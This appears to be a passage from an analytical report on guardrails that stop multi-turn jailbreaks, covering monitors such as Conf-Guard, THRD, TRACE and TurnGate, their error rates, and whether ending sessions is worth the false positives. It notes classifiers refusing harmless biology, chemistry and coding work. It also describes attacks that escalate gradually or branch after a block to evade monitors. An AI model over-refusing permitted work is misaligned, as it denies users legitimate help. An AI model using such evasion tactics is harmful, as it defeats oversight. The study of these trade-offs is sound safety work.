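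The stated probability is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that stops fewer attacks than expected. Zhang and colleagues found that results varied less as the set grew. The guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so an attacker who opens many sessions is more likely to succeed in at least one.

### How well does it work on real conversations?

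Zhang and colleagues generated most of their test attacks by having one language model attack another with 13 known strategies. They also tested Conf-Guard on attacks written by people, which they paired with harmless conversations from WildChat, one of the collections of real chats that Ensign and colleagues used. To compare methods fairly, they looked at the attack success rate when the false refusal rate, the share of harmless conversations that the system halts, was 5%:

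| Test | Conf-Guard | Best classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 attacking GPT-5 | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash attacking Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Human-written attacks, real harmless chats | 19.8% | 31.4% |
| Human-written attacks, real harmless chats, more compliant target | 47.2% | 56.2% |

In the last test, the researchers instructed the target model to put compliance ahead of safety, so that it would refuse few attacks on its own. The difference between the last two rows therefore reflects the target more than Conf-Guard. When a guardrail caught essentially nothing, about 51% of the human-written attacks succeeded against the ordinary target and all of them succeeded against the compliant one. Conf-Guard prevented roughly 60% of those successes with the ordinary target and 53% with the compliant one.

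The drop in performance from synthetic to human-written attacks is more worrying, because a provider's attackers and harmless users are both real people. But the human-written test had only 86 attacks and 86 harmless conversations with the ordinary target, so a 5% false refusal rate means about four wrongly ended conversations, and the margin of error on the 19.8% is nearly nine percentage points.

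A provider could stop more attacks by accepting more false refusals. With the more compliant target, raising the false refusal rate to 15% cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 19.1%, while lowering the false refusal rate to 1% increased attack success to 75.3%. A provider should choose the rate based on how harmful a wrongly ended session is and how rare attacks are. Limiting false refusals also weakens the guarantee. In the same test, with a classifier called WildGuard, a 5% false refusal rate corresponded to γ = 44.5%, meaning the guarantee covered fewer than half of all attacks.

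### When the next attack is unlike the last

The guarantee assumes that the calibration attacks and the next attack are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change how probable they are. This applies to whole conversations and not to the turns within them, so an attacker can still escalate from one turn to the next. Zhang and colleagues describe a developer who hires attackers at random from a fixed pool. The assumption holds if the next attack comes from the same pool.

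Real attackers don't come from the developer's pool, and they can invent strategies that nobody in it has tried. They can also learn from an ended session and change their approach in the next, which makes the second conversation depend on the first.

To see how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues calibrated Conf-Guard on ten of their strategies and tested it on the other three. The guarantee still held in most but not all cases. This is fairly encouraging, but the three unseen strategies were published methods not designed to defeat Conf-Guard. A provider would have to keep adding new attacks to its calibration set, and even then the guarantee would apply only to attacks like those already in it.

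Harmless conversations can also differ from what a developer expects. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that compares a new prompt's gradient with those of dangerous prompts, which tend to resemble one another. Here, a gradient describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make it more likely to begin its answer with "Sure". They applied the detector to conversations by scoring groups of consecutive user messages and keeping the highest score.

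The detector's performance was measured as the probability that it scores a random attack higher than a random harmless conversation, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It reached 0.98 when a language model had written the harmless conversations, but 0.76 when they were 2,000 real conversations from WildChat. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 8.74% of the synthetic conversations, it flagged 90.85% of the real ones.

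The synthetic conversations were short, polished exchanges about topics such as cooking and travel, while real users role-play, get upset and ask about sensitive subjects. Some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates, so not every flag was a mistake, but there were probably too few of these conversations to explain such a large difference. A provider that ended sessions using the threshold from the synthetic data would cut off nearly all its legitimate conversations.

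Giving the detector more of the conversation did not reliably help. On a Llama model, the detector performed best when it scored each message separately (0.81) and worst when it scored long stretches or the whole history (0.74). Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the dangerous one. On a Qwen model, the detector did better with longer inputs, but every result was close to guessing, with the best at 0.59.

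The detector did worst against Crescendo, the gradual attack that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied. Successful Crescendo attacks scored 0.50 when the detector read one message at a time and 0.31 when it read three, so they looked safer than ordinary chats. Crescendo gets the dangerous text from the model's replies, which this detector never reads, so the result supports Shen and colleagues' case for checking the draft reply.

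### Limited answers on the way to a stop

Conf-Guard either shows a reply or ends the conversation. Other designs have a response in between, which lets them act on weaker evidence. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, describe a system that answers normally when the risk is low, gives a limited answer when it is medium and refuses when it is high. It calculates the risk at each turn as:

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

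R is the risk of the current message, from 1 to 5. H is the risk from earlier turns, which rises if a language model judges that the conversation shows malicious intent or that the previous reply may have helped an attacker. H counts fully if the current message looks harmless (R = 1) and not at all if the message already has the highest risk (R = 5). The system also adds a penalty if the risk hasn't fallen over three consecutive turns.

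The system answers normally when F is at most 2.0 and refuses when F is above 3.5. Suppose a message has R = 2. With a clean history, F is 2, and the system answers normally. If the history instead has H = 2.5 (an invented value), F is 2 + 0.75 × 2.5, or about 3.9, and the system refuses the same message.

Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small models against X-Teaming, an automated attack in which several models plan and conduct a conversation of up to seven turns. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, THRD cut the attack success rate from 100% to 4.0% on one model and from 86.7% to 1.6% on the other. It caught only 18.0% and 29.1% of attacks at the first turn, but nearly all were recognizable by turn three, much sooner than the one in the ransomware example. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that THRD may be less effective when attackers spread their intent over much longer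 conversations. It also adds 15 to 22 seconds to every turn on their hardware, a delay many chatbot users would not tolerate.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, instead train the model itself to assess the conversation before each answer. The model proceeds in four steps:

1. It looks for 11 signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation, false authority or splitting a task into pieces.
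2. It makes the best case that the user is harmless and the best case that the user is an attacker, and scores each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the conversation a jailbreak score from 1 to 5.
4. It allows the request at a score of 1 or 2, answers with caution at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

The second step could help the administrator at turn eight, because the model has to consider the possibility of a recovery test before it decides. Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% for the undefended model and 31.4% for the next best defence. The model complied with 93.3% of sensitive but harmless requests, about the same as without the training. Most of the evidence on harmless users comes from single prompts, though the model also found almost no signs of manipulation in harmless multi-turn conversations.

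TRACE becomes stricter as an attack unfolds, without ending the session. It allowed 97% of requests at the first turn of attack conversations and declined 76% at the seventh. Miah and colleagues estimated the effort per successful jailbreak by dividing the attacker's average effort by the attack success rate. By this measure, a jailbreak took between 3 and 122 times as much effort with TRACE as without it, depending on the attack.

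### Stopping at the closure turn

Shen and colleagues built a monitor called TurnGate that tries to stop a conversation exactly at closure. It is a small language model that reads the history and the draft reply, then passes or blocks the reply. To train it, they created the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset, which contains 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker tried different routes to each harmful goal, and a language model judged at which turn the attacker had gathered enough information to succeed. That turn was labeled as closure. The harmless conversations use similar technical language, so a monitor can't do well just by reacting to alarming words.

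TurnGate was trained first on the labels and then with rewards that depended on when it blocked. It was rewarded for blocking at closure and penalised for blocking early, failing to block at closure, or blocking at any point in a harmless conversation.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations left alone | Attacks stopped at closure | Attacks stopped early | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
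| Same small model, trained only on labels for whole conversations | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| TurnGate after the first stage | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate after both stages | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

The second stage cut missed attacks by about 20 percentage points, but early stops account for 13 of those points. An early stop does no harm if the user is an attacker, though an honest user may have sent the same opening messages. TurnGate blocked 16.6% of the harmless conversations. These were deliberately difficult cases, so the rate should be lower in ordinary use, but a provider could hardly end harmless sessions at anything close to that rate.

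Shen and colleagues also tested TurnGate against an attacker that adapted to its decisions. After a block, this attacker could go back and try another route, much as a user can branch from an ended conversation in Anthropic's apps. The attack success rate rose from 26% with one round of attempts to nearly 68% with five.

### Does ending the session beat refusing one turn?

Among these designs, only THRD comes with a test of whether a system should stop permanently after an alarm. Once THRD refuses a message, it refuses every later message in the conversation without assessing it, so the session stays open but the user can do nothing useful in it.

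| Work | What happens after an alarm | Is ending compared with refusing one turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Conf-Guard | The conversation ends | No, it assumes ending |
| TurnGate | The reply is blocked and the episode ends | No, it assumes ending "as a proof of concept" |
| THRD | Every later message gets a refusal | Yes, in one experiment |
| TRACE | The model limits or declines one answer, then judges the next turn afresh | No, it assumes an open session |
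| Gradient-based detection | Nothing, because the study covers detection only | No |

Ma and colleagues switched off the permanent refusal and repeated the X-Teaming attack on a Llama model. The attack success rate rose from 1.59% to 5.15%, so attackers can sometimes recover after a refusal. Permanent refusal prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the absolute gain is small, at about seven in every 200 attempts. The experiment covers only one kind of attack on one small model.

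Nobody measured how the rule behind this gain affects harmless users over a whole conversation. Ma and colleagues tested for wrongful refusals with single prompts, which can't show the effect of refusing every later message. In a 20-turn conversation, a false alarm at turn two would deprive the user of one answer under ordinary refusal and 19 under THRD's rule. Ma and colleagues accept that the rule may be too conservative for general-purpose systems, and suggest a way for users to recover.

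TRACE already allows recovery because it reassesses the conversation at every turn. If it declines the script at turn eight, the administrator can explain at turn nine that the script is for a recovery test on an isolated machine, and the model will take that into account. An attacker can give the same explanation, and THRD would refuse both the attacker and the administrator without processing it.

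## How should wrongly ended sessions be counted?

A provider can count wrongly ended sessions per turn, per session or per user, and the rates can differ by a factor of hundreds. Suppose a classifier gives a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless turns, and every alarm ends the session. If the alarms are independent, a harmless session of 50 turns has a 0.999⁵⁰ chance of no false alarm, so the rule wrongly ends 4.9% of such sessions. A user who has 20 such sessions in a month has a 63% chance of having at least one wrongly ended.

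In general, a false alarm rate of f per turn ends a share 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of harmless sessions with n turns:

| False alarms per turn | 10-turn sessions ended | 50-turn sessions ended | 200-turn sessions ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

A provider that wants to end at most one in 1,000 harmless 50-turn sessions needs a classifier that gives a false alarm on at most one turn in 50,000. Long agent runs need an even lower rate, and their users usually have more work to lose.

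These figures are too high if false alarms cluster, as they probably do. The classifier reads much of the same text at every turn, so if something about the administrator's backups sets it off at turn eight, it would probably do so again at turn nine. A conversation about recipes might never set it off. With a rate of 0.1% per turn, the share of 50-turn sessions with a false alarm could be as low as 0.1%, if the affected sessions have one at every turn, or as high as 5%, if no session has more than one. The provider therefore can't calculate the session rate from the turn rate alone and has to count the affected sessions directly.

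### The error rates of constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published several error rates for its constitutional classifiers, which it trains on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what content to allow. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first versions, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. The rates don't all measure the same thing:

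| System | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, tuned to resist jailbreaks | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused | About 44% |
| Improved version with the same constitution | False positives on Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% |
| Version for chemical weapons only | Increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| Successor, December 2025 | Share of individual queries flagged | 0.05% |

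The 87% drop that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The 0.38% is an increase over what the model already refused, measured on whole conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of single queries. Cunningham and colleagues also ran their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production queries. This fairer comparison gives a drop of about a third.

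Anthropic's post also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. In the paper, it is the share of all queries that were flagged. Some of those may have been real attempts to get help with weapons, so the false positive rate could be lower. If every flag were a false alarm and the flags were independent, the rule would wrongly end 2.5% of 50-query sessions. The real figure is probably much smaller, because questions that resemble weapons research are likely to come from the same few users.

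Sample size matters too. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is only 19 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the earlier research, describes the increase as not statistically significant. That doesn't mean it was zero. If a provider checks 5,000 random harmless sessions and finds none wrongly ended, the true rate could still be as high as 0.06%, with the usual 95% confidence. On a service with ten million sessions a day, that would be 6,000 wrongly ended sessions daily.

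### Why most of the stopped sessions could be harmless

Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attack, and a rule ends 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless sessions. In a million sessions, the rule then ends 95 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions, or about 105 harmless sessions for every attack. Fewer than 1% of the sessions it ends are attacks, even though it classifies about 99% of all sessions correctly.

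*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins. The fallacy is to ignore the base rate, which is how common something is before anyone tests for it. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber people who have the disease.

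Axelsson then imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day. Two break-ins a day leave ten records each, so two records in 100,000 come from an intruder. With a detector that catches every such record and gives a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of the alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of the intruders' records, 58% of the alarms are still real. But if it gives a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, about 98% of the alarms are false even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits the usefulness of such a system.

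The same is true of ending sessions. In the example above, a rule that caught every attack instead of 95% would still end 100 harmless sessions per attack. The number falls much faster if the rule stops fewer harmless sessions. This table gives the number of harmless sessions ended for each attack stopped, assuming that the rule always catches 95% of attacks:

| Share of harmless sessions ended | Attacks are 1 in 1,000 sessions | Attacks are 1 in 10,000 | Attacks are 1 in 100,000 |
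|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53 | 526 | 5,263 |
| 1% | 11 | 105 | 1,053 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 11 | 105 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

The top row uses the false refusal rate at which Zhang and colleagues compared Conf-Guard with other methods. That is a reasonable way to rank classifiers, but if a provider ended 5% of harmless sessions, most of its stops would be wrong unless attacks were very common.

Axelsson was mainly concerned about the people who respond to alarms. Studies of power stations and other plants suggested to him that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false, and then treat every alarm with suspicion or ignore it. When software ends sessions automatically, no operator is there to start ignoring the alarms, so each false alarm ends a user's session, however many came before it.

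The abstract of *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring the alarms makes the system useless. A provider can avoid this by responding to weak evidence in a way that doesn't affect users. The successor system that Cunningham and colleagues tested has two stages, like Fable 5's cybersecurity screening, and its first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second. About 99% of the first stage's alarms would therefore have had no effect beyond using some extra computing power. A provider should count the sessions it ends rather than the alarms that trigger a second check.

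### How likely must an attack be?

A ratio of 105 harmless sessions to one attack might be a small price to prevent a catastrophe, and far too high a price to prevent a nuisance. To compare them, we need three quantities:

- C is the cost of ending a harmless session.
- H is the harm that a successful attack would do.
- Δ (delta) is how much ending the session reduces the probability of a successful attack.

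C and Δ must both be measured against the next milder response, which at turn eight of the ransomware example might be a refusal. The only benefit then counted for ending the session is removing the attacker's chance of obtaining the script later in that session.

Let p be the probability that the session is an attack, given everything the provider knows. Ending the session prevents an expected harm of p × H × Δ and imposes an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The provider should end the session if the harm prevented is greater than the cost, and rearranging this gives a rule about the odds:

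p / (1 − p) > C / (H × Δ)

The left side is the odds that the session is an attack. An alarm multiplies those odds by the rule's detection rate divided by its false alarm rate, which is 95% / 1% = 95 in the earlier example. Odds of 1 to 9,999 before the alarm become about 1 to 105 after it.

Here are two cases with invented numbers. In both, a wrongly ended session costs the user $20 more than a refusal would.

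| | Catastrophic attack | Minor attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the attack succeeds (H) | $1 billion | $1,000 |
| Reduction in its probability (Δ) | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |
| Expected harm prevented by ending an attack session (H × Δ) | $10 million | $50 |
| Odds needed to justify ending the session | 1 to 500,000 | 2 to 5 |
| How common such attacks are | 1 in 10 million sessions | 1 in 10,000 sessions |
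| Odds after an alarm | About 1 to 105,000 | About 1 to 105 |
| Better choice | End the session | Refuse and continue |

In the catastrophic case, the provider would wrongly end about 105,000 sessions for each attack it stopped, which would cost honest users $2.1 million and prevent $10 million of expected harm. In the minor case, honest users would lose $2,100 to prevent $50 of harm. To justify ending a session in the minor case, the provider would need further evidence that made an attack about 42 times as likely.

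The catastrophic case depends on a base rate that nobody can measure well. If such attacks were rarer than about one in 48 million sessions, it would be better to refuse and continue. The base rate must also describe the same kind of attack as H. If a provider combined the harm of a catastrophe with the frequency of ordinary jailbreaks, one in 10,000, the rule would require closing the whole service, because even in sessions with no alarm the odds of an attack, about 1 to 198,000, would be high enough to justify ending them.

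The ransomware script falls between these cases. Suppose H is $1 million and C is again $20. If ending the session reduces the attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, the provider needs odds of at least 1 to 500, and the alarm's odds of 1 to 105 are high enough. If the attacker can easily start again, the reduction might be only a tenth of a percentage point. The provider would then need odds of at least 1 to 50, which the alarm doesn't reach, so it should refuse the request instead. If the attacker can branch from turn seven without losing anything, Δ is zero and no odds justify ending the session.

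The formula adds up harms and benefits regardless of who receives them. When a provider ends a session, the victims of ransomware benefit and the administrator is harmed. The formula also treats 100 wrong stops as equally bad whether they happen to 100 people or to one person 100 times. Losing one session may be a minor annoyance, but a person who loses every session can't use the product.

### Who gets stopped?

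Suppose 1,000 users have 20 sessions each, and a safeguard interrupts 5% of the sessions. That same 5% average could mean one interruption for every user, or 20 interruptions for each of 50 users and none for the rest.

Claude Fable 5 was closer to the uneven pattern. When it launched in June 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The usual result was a fallback to a weaker model, which disrupts the user's work less than losing the session, but the figures still show whose work a classifier is likely to flag. In August, Anthropic said it had intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". It feared that Fable 5 could help someone develop a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

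For some people, the interruption rate was close to 100%. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported a fallback on the first turn of "essentially every session", even after inputs like "Hello". SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* quotes the head of an IBM research team as saying the model rejected tasks as innocent as reading a blog post. Another security expert found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

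Independent tests show the same concentration. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback because of "a high rate of refusals" (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports how the scores changed when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the same comparison for the next version, released in September.

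| Test | Model | Score with fallback | Score if fallbacks count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall) | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Vals Index (overall) | Fable 5.1 | 67.87% | 66.85% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th, while its overall score barely changed. Exam questions are not attacks, so nearly all of its refusals on this benchmark were false positives in the ordinary sense. With a fallback, a science student would still have got the right answer to more than nine questions in ten, compared with little more than half if each alarm had ended the session.

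The share of tasks that triggered a fallback varied just as widely. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports about 8% on a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 needed a fallback for 195 of 262 tasks. Differences can be large even within one science. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, found that Fable 5's refusals were overwhelmingly on questions about biologics. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that their classifiers caused a clearer rise in false positives on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

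The hidden limit on developing language models was also concentrated in a few organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimates that it affected 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, the limit would have affected at least 30% of requests from the affected organisations. The real figure could be lower, because organisations that develop language models may send more traffic than most. But Anthropic gave both percentages, so readers can see that a limit affecting very little traffic overall could still be a serious obstacle for a few organisations.

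Anthropic's updates later reduced the interruptions, though not equally for everyone. In August it cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing, mainly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, so a patient asking about lab results could see nearly all the interruptions disappear while a virologist saw little change. In September, Axios reported that some users of Fable 5.1 could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic did not give the starting rate with either percentage, so we can't tell how many interruptions remained.

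Averages can also improve because the most affected people leave. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. When Anthropic accepts one, Fable's fallback rate goes down without any change to the classifiers. Those users are better off, but the rate also goes down if a frustrated biologist switches to a competitor.

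### Does a deliberate block count as an error?

Harmless requests can trigger a classifier either because it misjudges them or because the provider has deliberately set it to block them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests "that we know are likely benign" as a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

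The margin makes the boundary stricter, so fewer harmful requests get past a classifier that can't perfectly separate them from harmless ones. It also limits the damage from small jailbreaks. An attacker who gets just past the boundary receives only help that was probably harmless anyway, and needs a much better jailbreak to reach anything dangerous.

Anthropic illustrated this with an incident from June, when researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration. It concluded that the method exposed only routine defensive work. Still, it trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also causes more false alarms in ordinary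 coding.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* gives an idea of how much performance a model can lose. When Fable 5 returned in July, it scored 54.8% on Mercor's software engineering test, about ten points lower than in June. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier. The score was still 9.5 points above Opus 4.8's, and results on other professional tasks hardly changed.

The new block is hard to justify on its direct effects under the decision rule, because Δ is close to zero if an attacker can get the same help from a weaker model. But the US government had imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of Amazon's findings, and Anthropic had withdrawn the model from everyone. The new classifier was part of Anthropic's response, and the controls were lifted. Getting the model back was a large benefit to users that the formula doesn't include.

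Anthropic has been inconsistent about calling blocks within the margin false positives. Its June post does so. Its August post defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope, and then includes very low-risk requests within the margin. Its safety documentation for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block" and separately discusses the harmless uses blocked out of caution. Under a literal reading of that definition, a provider could widen its margin, stop many more honest people and report no increase in false positives.

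The choice of definition can change the result enormously. Suppose a provider examines 1,000 blocked requests and finds the following (the numbers are invented):

| Type of request | Number |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests from attackers | 10 |
| Requests with both harmful and legitimate uses, from honest users | 290 |
| Probably harmless requests within the safety margin | 500 |
| Harmless requests that the provider meant to allow | 200 |

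False positives make up 20% of the total if they include only the blocks that the provider did not intend, 70% if they also include the margin, and 99% if they include every honest user who was blocked.

The narrow definition lets the engineers who build the classifier measure how often it departs from its instructions, but it is the wrong measure of the safeguard's burden on users. The administrator loses the same seven turns whether the classifier made a mistake or worked as designed, so C should include every honest user whose session is ended. Counting these sessions doesn't imply that the provider was wrong to end them, because the decision rule already allows a provider to stop harmless sessions when the harm it prevents is large enough.

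### What a provider should report

A useful report on ended sessions would include at least these figures:

| Figure | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Wrong stops per turn, per session and per user, with typical session lengths | A small rate per turn can be a large rate per user |
| The same rates for each field of work | A low average can include a near-total block on one profession |
| Deliberate and accidental stops, listed separately | A wider safety margin should not look like an improvement |
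| Severity, including the work lost | Losing a greeting is not like losing a day's analysis |
| Time until the user is back at the same point | Two equally common errors can differ greatly in cost |
| Appeals made, appeals upheld and time to a decision | Users need a remedy, and the provider needs to learn of its mistakes |

Providers already have some of this information, such as the category that Anthropic gives developers with each refusal. But that category describes the topic of the alarm, not the user's profession. To turn a count of alarms into a rate, the provider also needs the number of harmless sessions in the same field, including those that raised no alarm.

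The harm done by a wrong stop depends heavily on when it comes. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports tests of the model on biological data analysis. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had begun the analysis. In the median such case, it had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback so that users don't lose this progress. If the provider ended the session instead, it would still count as one wrong stop, the same as a session ended after the user had only typed a greeting.

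A provider can add such cases together by measuring recovery time. If an honest user loses 20 minutes on average to a wrongly ended session, the earlier ratio of 105 to one means that honest users lose 35 hours for each attack stopped. The provider could set a limit on this figure in advance, much as IEC 61511 requires a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function in a plant.

Someone has to examine a random sample of ended sessions to find out which were wrongly ended. Erbacher et al. (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argue that researchers should analyse false positives as thoroughly as the attacks a system detects. Deciding whether a session was wrongly ended takes some judgement. A reviewer who reads the ransomware conversation can't tell an administrator from an attacker any better than the classifier could, so the report should also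 state how many cases the reviewers could not decide.

Appeals cannot replace a random sample. Many honest users will start again or leave instead of appealing, and some attackers will appeal to try to get their session back. Suppose a provider wrongly ends 1,000 sessions, 50 of the users appeal, and 40 of them succeed. If the provider counted only successful appeals, it would report 40 wrongly ended sessions and miss the other 960.

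## Can the stopping rule be turned against the people it protects?

Many websites lock an account after a few failed logins. This hinders people who are guessing the password, but it also lets a stranger lock the owner out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. A rule that ends sessions carries a similar risk if someone other than the user can trigger it.

### How a limit on guesses works

Pinkas and Sander (2002), in *Securing Passwords Against Dictionary Attacks*, describe an attacker whose program makes 100 login attempts a second. If the owner picked the password from a list of 10,000 common words, the program will find it within 100 seconds. If the site locks the account for an hour after every five failures, the program can try only five words an hour and needs about 83 days to try the whole list.

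NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow at most 100 failed logins in a row before a site must disable the login method used. 100 guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The same number of guesses covers 1% of the 10,000-word list, and probably more than 1% of the people who use it, because some words are more popular. In *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, NIST therefore also tells sites to reject common passwords, so that an attacker will probably reach the limit before guessing correctly.

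A low limit also catches honest people. Brostoff and Sasse (2003), in *Ten Strikes and You're Out*, analysed ten weeks of logins by 386 users exempt from the usual limit, and found that 10% of attempts failed. They predicted that allowing ten failures instead of three would cut requests for password reminders by up to 44%. The added risk is small, since ten guesses cover 0.1% of the 10,000-word list and three cover 0.03%. A simulation in *You Have Three Tries Before Lockout* also suggested that a limit of three may be too strict.

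Brostoff and Sasse expected more than half of the reminder requests to remain under a ten-attempt limit. Ten failures in a row would almost never happen if each attempt failed independently, so people who have forgotten a password probably keep failing however many attempts they get. Chatbot users may have the same problem. If something about the administrator's work sets off the classifier, a higher limit on alarms will only delay the stop.

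### Locking out somebody else

The site can't tell who is typing a wrong password, so anyone who knows a username can use up the owner's attempts. Pinkas and Sander report that bidders in Yahoo's auctions locked their rivals' accounts this way. They also cite a news article suggesting that eBay avoided lockouts for such reasons, including the expense of helping locked-out customers. They put that expense at more than $25 per call.

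In *Account Lockouts*, Liu, Squires and colleagues tried the attack on a test account at a multinational company, with the company's permission. About 200 wrong passwords a minute kept the account locked for as long as the attack lasted, using only 13 kilobytes of traffic per second. The researchers chose that rate to defeat even a very lenient policy that locks an account for 30 seconds after 100 wrong passwords. One security institute recommends a stricter policy of a 30-minute lock after five wrong passwords, and 240 wrong passwords a day would be enough to keep an account locked under that policy.

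Among 2,066 organisations examined, about 58% of the universities and 77% of the companies had login pages open to this attack. The damage can spread because many people use one account to log in to many services. One provider of such accounts served more than 42,000 websites.

An attacker who doesn't care which account to break into can avoid the limit. Suppose a site has 100,000 users, half of whom chose their passwords from the 10,000-word list. If the attacker tries one word on every account, about five will open on average, and no account will have more than one failed attempt. A limit per account can therefore fail to stop a broad attack while giving a spiteful bidder an easy way to lock out a rival.

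### Softer limits

NIST's *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts* explains that most automatic lockouts are temporary because of the potential for denial of service. OWASP's *Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, a requirement from a web security organisation, lists lockout attacks as a threat in their own right, alongside password guessing. NIST and OWASP suggest several compromises, each of which has a weakness:

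| Compromise | How it helps the owner | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Waits that grow after each failure, for example from 30 seconds to an hour | A few typing mistakes cost little time | An attacker can keep the wait at its longest |
| A test that is easy for people and hard for programs, such as a CAPTCHA | The site can slow down guessing without locking the account | Some older software can't display the test, and programs can now solve some versions |
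| Limits on the source of the attempts, such as an internet address | Failures from elsewhere don't block the owner | An attacker can use thousands of hijacked computers |
| Checks on whether a login fits the owner's habits | A familiar device or place counts in the owner's favour | The owner may be travelling or using a new device |

Pinkas and Sander proposed the second of these as a replacement for lockouts. Van Oorschot and Stubblebine later modified that method in *On Countering Online Dictionary Attacks with Login Histories and Humans-in-the-Loop* to take account of earlier failed logins, so that legitimate users would face fewer tests. Liu and colleagues designed ways to sort login attempts into separate pools so that legitimate users could bypass a lock. All these measures are meant to stop a stranger's failures from counting against the owner.

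NIST also advises sites to disregard earlier failed logins once the owner logs in successfully. A correct password is good evidence that the user is the owner, but the administrator in the ransomware example can't type anything that proves the script is for a recovery test. A chatbot that counts alarms therefore has no obvious time to reset the count.

### When can a stranger set off the stop?

A stopping rule is harder to turn against users than a password lockout. A stranger can lock someone out of an account by repeatedly failing to log in, but can't normally type into someone else's conversation. If only the user's own messages can trigger the stop, an attacker can use it only to end their own session.

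This protection disappears when other people's text enters the session, such as a web page, an email, a colleague's file or a page from a company's internal wiki. Any of these can trigger a block on Anthropic's Fable models. The models' checks also run in Claude Code and Claude for Microsoft 365, where much of the text may come from other people.

Such a block usually leads to a fallback or a refusal rather than an ended session, but the user may be charged for it and may find it hard to get past. Anthropic says editing the previous message before retrying often helps, but rewording a question doesn't change a web page the model has already read.

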